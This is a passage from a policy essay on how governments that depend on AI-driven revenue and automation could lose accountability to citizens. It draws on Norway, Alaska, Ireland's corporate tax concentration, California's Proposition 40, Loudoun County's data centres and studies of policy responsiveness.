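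Norway's experience is encouraging for countries such as Germany or Britain, which would also start with established elections and courts. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. But about 70 percent of Norway's state revenue comes from sources other than oil, including high taxes on wages and spending. Its example therefore shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but not what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes.

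Alaska is closer to that situation. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax. Part of its oil revenue goes into a fund that has paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend since 1982. Alaskans have defended the dividend. In 1999, state leaders asked voters whether the government could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and about 83 percent said no. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker used a veto to halve the dividend to about $1,000. The veto made him unpopular, and he dropped out of the next election, which Mike Dunleavy won after promising larger payments.

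Alaskans punished a politician who cut their dividend even though they pay no state income tax. It probably helped that everyone gets the dividend at about the same time and notices when it shrinks. But they haven't fully protected it. The state has paid less than its legal formula requires every year since 2016, and the dividend was only $1,000 in 2025. Defending the dividend has also put pressure on public services. In 2019, Governor Dunleavy tried to pay for larger dividends partly by cutting the state university's funding, and his opponents started a campaign to remove him from office. Alaskans also still pay federal taxes, and the US Constitution protects their right to vote, so a state governor has much less power over them than a national ruler would.

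Pensioners also have political power that doesn't depend on the taxes they currently pay. They owe no payroll tax on their pensions, yet Social Security and Medicare account for more than a third of US federal spending. From 2016 to 2020, the British government froze most working-age benefits but raised the state pension each year by the highest of price inflation, wage growth or 2.5 percent.

Votes are a large part of the explanation. In US presidential elections, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over vote, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. Pensioners also have advantages that people who lose their work to machines may lack. Many paid contributions for decades and regard the pension as something they earned. Younger voters expect to be old one day and have parents who need the money. A graduate who never finds a first job can't point to past contributions. The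 British benefit freeze may be a better guide than the pension increases to how a government would treat that graduate.

### Votes, strikes and soldiers

Elections give people influence whether or not they pay taxes. If automation put a quarter of adults out of work, few parties could win by ignoring them. Besley and Burgess's study of Indian states supports this. India's national income tax exempts farm income, so most villagers who lost their crops paid little direct tax. State governments still sent more help where elections were more competitive and more people read newspapers.

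Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue but decide less. Ministers might rely on AI systems to advise them and to write and interpret laws, and voters might find the results too complicated to challenge. This is a prediction, and the research on oil states neither supports nor refutes it.

The strongest argument is that AI could weaken several kinds of public influence over government at once. Oil revenue frees a ruler from needing taxes, but the ruler still needs people to run government offices and serve as soldiers and police. AI could reduce that need too.

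| Source of influence | Norway | Saudi Arabia | A democracy where AI does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Strong, because most revenue comes from outside oil | Weak | Weak, unless people's spending still provides much of the revenue |
| Work and strikes | Strong | Weak, because strikes are illegal and most private-sector workers are foreign | Weak |
| Refusal by soldiers, police and officials | Possible | Possible | Weaker wherever machines replace them |
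| National elections | Yes | No | Yes, as long as the government respects the result |

For a rough estimate, suppose a government plans something that most people oppose, and each of the four sources of influence in the table independently has an even chance of stopping it. The plan then goes ahead about 6 percent of the time. If people lose their influence as taxpayers, that rises to 12.5 percent, an increase researchers could easily miss in a study of a few oil-rich democracies. If strikes and refusals also stop working, the plan goes ahead half the time.

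These kinds of influence support each other, so votes alone may protect people less well than the calculation suggests. Someone has to count the votes honestly, and a president who loses has to believe that the army won't help them stay. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Commanders later testified that they hadn't carried out orders to drag lawmakers out, and within hours the lawmakers voted to end martial law. Machines that followed the president's orders might have cleared the building.

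Drago and Laine cite a much older example of how weapons affect politics, from research by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small warrior elite could have bronze weapons, and that elite came to hold most of the power. Iron later made it possible to arm a large part of the population. Armies grew, power spread to more people and economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could reverse this if a few people controlled them.

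No country has lost all these kinds of influence at once, so neither oil states nor tax experiments can show how a democracy would cope. But a country could collect most of its revenue from AI companies and still keep people in charge of its army, police, courts and polling stations. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this arrangement would last, because a country that kept people in these jobs might fall behind military rivals that didn't. International rules could reduce that pressure, but governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade and still haven't decided whether any rules will be binding.

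## What changes when a few firms supply much of the revenue

A government could keep people in charge of its army, police and courts and still depend on a handful of companies for its money. Automation doesn't have to cause this, because a government could tax capital heavily without relying on any one owner if millions of households owned the robots and software, directly or through pension funds. But if five companies owned them, the treasury would depend on each one far more than it ever has on a single wage earner.

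### A million taxpayers or five

Suppose two countries each raise $20 billion a year by taxing automated production. A million small firms own the machines in one country, while five companies own them in the other and pay $4 billion each.

| | A million small firms | Five large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Tax that each one pays | $20,000 | $4 billion |
| Revenue lost if one leaves | 0.0001 percent | 20 percent |
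| Cost to each one of raising the tax by a tenth | $2,000 | $400 million |
| Typical yearly swing in total revenue | 0.03 percent | 13 percent |

The last row assumes that each payer's tax bill typically varies by 30 percent from year to year and that these changes are unrelated across payers. The total then typically varies by 30 percent divided by the square root of the number of payers. Shocks that hit everyone don't cancel out in either country. A recession hurts a million shops at once, and a collapse in demand for AI would hurt all five companies.

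A company that pays a fifth of a government's revenue can threaten to leave or invest elsewhere. It may not have to make the threat, because officials can work out what its departure would cost and drop a proposal before anyone objects. Political scientists call this structural power. It depends on the company having something it can move, such as patents or planned investments.

The five companies also have more reason to lobby. A small firm would not hire a lobbyist to save $2,000 a year, but spending $20 million to save $400 million is a good investment. Five chief executives can also coordinate easily. The companies hold information the government needs, such as how much AI they sell and to whom, and they can withhold it, just as ADP stopped sending payroll data to the Federal Reserve.

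Complaints from everyone else become easier to ignore. Workers can't stop an automated factory by striking. Customers can boycott a company only if they have money to spend, and a firm that sells mainly to other businesses has little to fear from households that have lost their wages. Those households can still vote, but they lose the influence that some writers think people gain by paying taxes.

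### Ireland's largest companies

Many American multinationals run their international business through Irish subsidiaries, so Ireland taxes profits on sales made all over the world. According to *Corporation Tax* (2026), published by Revenue, the Irish tax authority, corporation tax raised €32.9 billion in 2025, almost a third of all tax. This excludes back taxes that a European court ruling forced Ireland to collect. Of the 84,591 companies that paid, 267 supplied €27 billion. The ten largest supplied €18.6 billion, or 56 percent of corporation tax, and provided 28,331 jobs, about 1 percent of the country's total. Their employees paid just over €1 billion in income tax.

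The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the state's budget watchdog, estimated that three corporate groups, each of which can include several companies, paid about 43 percent of Ireland's corporation tax in 2025. The news site The Journal, which reported the estimate in *It wouldn’t take much to wobble the country’s finances right now*, identifies the groups as Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly. The council has to estimate because companies' tax bills are confidential. Cronin (2026), in *More concentration, more risk*, put the share at 46 percent for 2024 and acknowledged that the method is crude.

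Payments from Ireland's largest corporate taxpayers have been volatile. The ten companies that paid the most in 2022 paid €13.0 billion that year and €11.0 billion the next. One drug company dropped out of the top three in 2023 after its profits fell sharply. The Irish Times' *Budget day looms amid first hints of uncertainty over corporation tax* (2026) names Pfizer as the example of how quickly fortunes can change. In 2025, computer makers paid €1.7 billion less than the year before, while drug makers paid €3.2 billion more. Total receipts still rose every year from 2021 to 2025, because whenever one large payer faltered, others did better. Ireland's reliance on a few companies therefore creates a risk of volatile revenue, but has not yet led to a fall.

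Ireland's Department of Finance estimates that €18.8 billion of the 2026 corporate tax receipts can't be explained by activity in the domestic economy. Without that money, the surplus would become a deficit of almost €11 billion. Bloomberg Tax's *Ireland Warns of Large Deficit if Corporate Tax Receipts Shrink* (2025) reports that in the government's worst case, receipts would return to their 2020 level and the deficit would reach nearly €30 billion by 2030. The estimate of "excess" receipts is rough, and officials have raised it nearly every year as receipts grew, so politicians can easily discount it.

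If a technology group moved its patents out of Ireland, the government could lose billions in tax revenue while employment stayed the same. Hardship would follow only when the government cut spending or raised other taxes.

The official warnings probably helped persuade the government to create two state savings funds and limit spending growth to 5 percent, though it soon broke the limit, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s economy increasingly built on shaky foundations* (2026). The government plans to spend 90 percent of corporation tax revenue between 2028 and 2030, and The Irish Times' *Ifac accuses Government of ‘Jenga budgeting’ with spending increases* (2026) reports that it has also cut VAT for restaurants and hotels and the duty on fuel. Revenue from other sources has dropped to its lowest share of national income in more than 20 years.

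The plans imply borrowing to fill the savings funds, which are due to receive €36 billion by 2030. The Irish Times' *Borrowing to save* (2026) reports the watchdog's reasoning that this would probably pay off, because the larger fund should earn about 7.5 percent a year while the state borrows at about 3.5 percent. But if technology shares crashed, the fund could lose money in the same year that Apple and Microsoft paid less tax.

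It is harder to show that the companies have influenced Irish policy. The most suggestive case began in 2016, when the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, more than Ireland then collected in corporation tax in a year. Ireland fought the order in court alongside Apple and lost in 2024. The government said it was defending its right to set its own tax rules and its reputation for applying them predictably. A country with fewer multinationals would have had less reason to refuse the money. But Ireland chose low corporate taxes long before Apple became a large taxpayer, so the case doesn't prove that Apple dictated the decision.

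The tax rate for the largest companies has since risen from 12.5 to 15 percent under an international agreement on minimum taxes. The companies did not leave, and moving would have saved them little because many other countries adopted the same minimum. The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) reports record receipts for November 2026.

### California's technology shares

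Much of California's revenue depends on the stock market, including some of what it collects by taxing wages. Technology companies withhold income tax on the shares they give employees, based on the price on the day employees receive them, so the state collects more from the same job when the price rises. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, estimates that stock pay at large technology companies supplies about 10 percent of the income tax that employers withhold, or roughly $10 billion a year.

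This makes withheld tax a worse guide to how workers are doing. In 2025, withholding on everything except these share payments grew by about 8 percent a year, though employment in California was flat and total pay rose by only about 2 percent. The office suspects that the stock market explains much of this too, in ways its data don't capture. In late 2022, after share prices had fallen, withholding was nearly $3 billion lower than a year earlier, though jobs and wages had barely changed. A government can keep its wage taxes and still lose some of the warning they give if a large part of the tax comes from people whose pay follows the price of a few companies' shares.

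The Nasdaq Composite index fell by 5.5 percent on November 5, 2026 (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Two weeks later, California's Legislative Analyst's Office published its yearly forecast, *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), which describes the stock market boom as an apparent speculative bubble that seems to be losing steam. As a precaution, the forecast assumes less revenue than recent collections suggest, which would leave the state with a deficit of $2 billion in fiscal 2027–28. Riquelmy, in *California advised to watch for stock market bust when budgeting*, reports that the projected deficit grows to about $15 billion in 2028–29 and almost $20 billion in 2030–31.

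If share prices instead peaked at the end of 2026 and crashed during 2027, the deficits would be around $35 billion a year, far more than California's reserves could cover. To close even the $15 billion gap, the state would have to undo essentially every expansion of services since 2019–20, including public health insurance for undocumented adults, or pass a new tax larger than the existing one on top earners, according to CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026). Most of the people who lost services would own few technology shares.

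The slow budget cycle adds to the risk of relying on a few firms for revenue. In Jefferson Public Radio's *California's budget outlook has improved, but state remains vulnerable to market downturn* (2026), Ann Hollingshead, an analyst at the budget office, points out that markets fall within hours or days, while lawmakers pass a budget that has to hold for up to 18 months. In November, voters doubled the limit on the state's savings to 20 percent of its general tax revenue, but the larger reserve will help only if the state has time to fill it before a downturn.

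### The fight over a billionaire tax

Proposition 40, on California's November 2026 ballot, also showed how hard a few large taxpayers will fight a tax. It would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mainly to pay for health care. About 52 percent of voters rejected it. Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters (Hwang 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). Other reports give somewhat different totals, depending on which committees they count.

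Spending so much made financial sense for the donors. Ynetnews' *The 'Avengers' won* puts the fortune of Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, at about $260 billion, so the tax could have cost him $13 billion. He gave $102 million, less than 1 percent of that. If the tax had raised the $100 billion its supporters expected, it would have been worth about $2,500 to each Californian, too little for most people to spend much on a campaign. Around 80 donors financed the main opposition committee, and some held weekly calls to compare polls and press each other for money. The donors stayed out of the advertisements, which featured emergency workers and local organizations.

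Opponents also threatened to leave. Dolan and Iyer report in *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires* that technology executives said they would move their homes and even their businesses. IBTimes UK's *California Voters Reject Prop 40 Billionaire Tax After Seven Moguls Fled* describes a paper by the Stanford economists Joshua Rauh and Benjamin Jaros, who estimate that seven billionaires left before the cutoff date, taking about 30 percent of the state's billionaire wealth with them, and that the tax would have raised only about $30 billion. Gabriel Zucman, who helped design the tax, replies that some of the seven, including Brin, probably still counted as residents. The state's budget adviser expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars and possibly reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year, as HeadTopics' *California billionaires tax fails*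 reports.

The donors' money may not have decided the vote. Governor Gavin Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, both opposed the tax, and one-time wealth taxes are hard to pass anywhere. The same electorate made a higher income tax on top earners permanent. WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* adds that voters upheld a tax on incomes above $1 million in Washington State and approved higher rates for high earners in Colorado. Even if the donors influenced the wealth tax vote, they did not protect the rich from income taxes.

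Proposition 42 may matter more in the long run. It passed narrowly with support from the same donors, and it bars California from taxing people's financial assets in the future. If automation moves income from wages to share prices, the state will have one fewer way to tax the owners. Lawmakers can't override the measure, so reversing it would take another statewide vote.

### Loudoun County's data centers

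People in the industry call Loudoun County, Virginia, near Washington, D.C., the data center capital of the world. According to the *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) from the Loudoun Coalition, a civic group, data centers account for 45 percent of the county's local taxes and 69 percent of the year's increase in revenue.

Much of this revenue comes from a tax of $4.15 a year on every $100 of equipment. Owners can't easily move a data center, but they can stop replacing the equipment inside it. Suppose a company has $1 billion of servers and their taxable value falls by a quarter each year. The county collects $41.5 million in the first year and $31.1 million in the second, unless the company buys new ones. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund* describes a year when companies upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, mainly because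 of problems with the electricity grid, and the county received less than it had forecast. The next year, the county forecast more cautiously and received more than it had planned for.

These forecasting errors happened while revenue was growing, so Loudoun is not an example of a collapse, but the county has prepared for one. It created a reserve in 2023, and Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* lists a further $47.7 million for it. The county also uses surplus data center revenue to pay for construction that it would otherwise have borrowed for. A county can delay construction, such as a new road, if revenue falls, but Ireland has put most of its extra revenue into day-to-day spending, such as salaries, which is much harder to cut.

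Local politicians have been willing to tax the industry. Neighboring Prince William County decided in 2025 to raise its tax rate on computer equipment from $3.70 to $4.15, matching Loudoun's, and to lower its tax on cars, according to WTOP's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025). Data centers need to be close to existing cables and customers, so a county can tax them without losing them all.

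The industry's influence is clearer at the state level. Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales tax. Officials originally expected this to cost about $1.5 million a year. It cost roughly $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*. When the state Senate tried to repeal the exemption, the dispute held up Virginia's two-year budget. SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia* reports that Buddy Rizer, Loudoun's head of economic development, urged lawmakers to keep the state's commitment to the industry. The whole state gives up the sales tax, while Loudoun collects a large share of the property tax, which helps pay for its schools, so the industry can find allies there without making threats.

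### Does policy follow the preferences of the rich?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, used 1,779 survey questions about proposed US policies from 1981 to 2002. It compared the opinions of people on middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and large interest groups with whether the government adopted each proposal within four years. The government adopted 18 percent of proposed changes when about a fifth of the affluent group favored them, and 45 percent when four-fifths did. Once Gilens and Page took account of the affluent and the interest groups, the views of people on middle incomes had almost no effect on adoption.

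Critics reanalyzed the same data. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that the middle-income and affluent groups agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent group got what it wanted 53 percent of the time and the middle-income group 47 percent. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the two groups' opinions are so similar that the original method could miss ordinary people's influence.

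This leaves the rich with an advantage, but its size is in dispute. The studies also provide little evidence about the influence of five companies. Someone at the 90th income percentile is closer to a dentist than to a billionaire founder, and most of the 1,779 proposals had nothing to do with taxing a particular industry. Research on Germany by Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer (2021) also found that political decisions tracked the opinions of richer people more closely, although private money plays a much smaller part in German elections. This suggests that limiting campaign donations wouldn't be enough to make influence equal.

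### Fewer protests, the same grievances

People who can't strike or finance a campaign can still protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman examined whether facial recognition limits protest in China. They combined records of local unrest with a database of almost three million government purchases. After unrest in an area, local authorities bought more facial recognition systems and more high-resolution cameras to use with them.

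It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced protest, because police buy cameras where they expect trouble. The study gets around this by using the weather, which affects how much people protest and which nobody controls. In areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that usually favors protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. This evidence is indirect, and places with more cameras may also have stricter policing in other ways, but the result is hard to explain if the technology did nothing.

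When surveillance cameras reduce protests, officials cannot tell from the drop whether people have become more content. A central government that judges the mood of a province by counting its protests would conclude that things had improved, even though the grievances remained. The evidence comes from a study of an authoritarian state, and courts and newspapers in a democracy can limit how police use such systems. The study also found that companies with surveillance contracts went on to develop more software for both the government and commercial customers, so the state's demand for control strengthened its suppliers.

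### When the state owns shares in the firms it regulates

Public ownership would let a government share in AI profits, but it would also give the government a reason to protect them. Suppose the state owns half of an AI company worth $1 trillion, as it might under Senator Sanders's bill. A safety rule that delayed a product and lowered the company's value by 5 percent would reduce the value of the public fund by $25 billion. Corporate tax already gives governments an interest in companies' profits, but at 21 percent that interest is less than half as large. The president would appoint the fund's commission and already chooses the heads of many regulatory agencies.

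Voters would have the same conflict. If every American received $1,000 a year from the fund, a rule that threatened the payment might be unpopular even if it prevented harm, much as Alaskans have resisted cuts to their oil dividend.

The United States already has smaller versions of this problem. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for export licenses. The government restricts these exports to protect national security, but under the agreement it would earn more by allowing more of them. It also took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel that month.

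Norway reduces the conflict by having its sovereign wealth fund invest only abroad and hold no more than 10 percent of a company's voting shares. A fund with small stakes in many industries also has less reason to protect one of them, because it loses money when that industry harms the others. But Norway is also the majority owner of its largest oil company, Equinor, and has separate public bodies to run the business, set policy and enforce the rules. *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (Thurber, Hults and Heller, 2011) compared ten oil-producing countries and found that this separation worked where the state was competent and political parties had to compete for power. Elsewhere it was often hard to implement. The United States or Germany could probably manage it, though the separation would become harder to maintain if the fund paid for a large part of public welfare.

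State ownership can also help regulators, because a government with a seat on the board learns about products and risks that the company might not otherwise reveal. Whether officials would use that knowledge to restrict the company depends on who appoints them and what they are supposed to achieve.

### Why a few large payers may be easier to tax

Tax collectors often prefer large companies. Ireland could check four-fifths of its corporation tax by auditing only 267 companies, while the 68,341 smallest payers supply less than 2 percent. Large firms keep detailed accounts that hundreds of employees and outside auditors see, so hiding sales is harder for Microsoft than for a plumber who takes cash. The main difficulty with multinationals is deciding which country may tax their profits, and the minimum tax has made moving those profits between countries less rewarding.

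Large companies are also politically easy to tax. In 1997, Britain's new Labour government raised about £5 billion from a one-time tax on privatized utilities, which had few defenders and could not move their pipes and cables abroad. Most voters in the poll that Ramzanali cites want new taxes on AI and big technology companies. A tax on five unpopular firms can win more votes than a tax on every shopper. This argument applies best to companies that can't leave, as in Loudoun, and least to those with much of their value in patents or shares.

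Tax revenue may not stay concentrated in a few firms. If competitors can run cheap open models on ordinary rented computers, a firm with an expensive model can't charge monopoly prices for long, and thousands of businesses would share the gains from automation. The government would then have no dominant taxpayer to fear. But in RAND's projections, revenue is lowest when AI is cheap and displaced workers don't find new jobs. Even cheap models need data centers and chips, whose owners could become the new large taxpayers.

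Governments can limit their dependence on a few firms while the money is still coming in. The Irish watchdog recommends a legal limit on spending growth, broader taxes and saving more corporation tax revenue. Countries can also agree on a minimum tax rate, so that a company gains little by moving. A country that goes further than its neighbors, for instance by introducing a token tax alone, doesn't have that protection.
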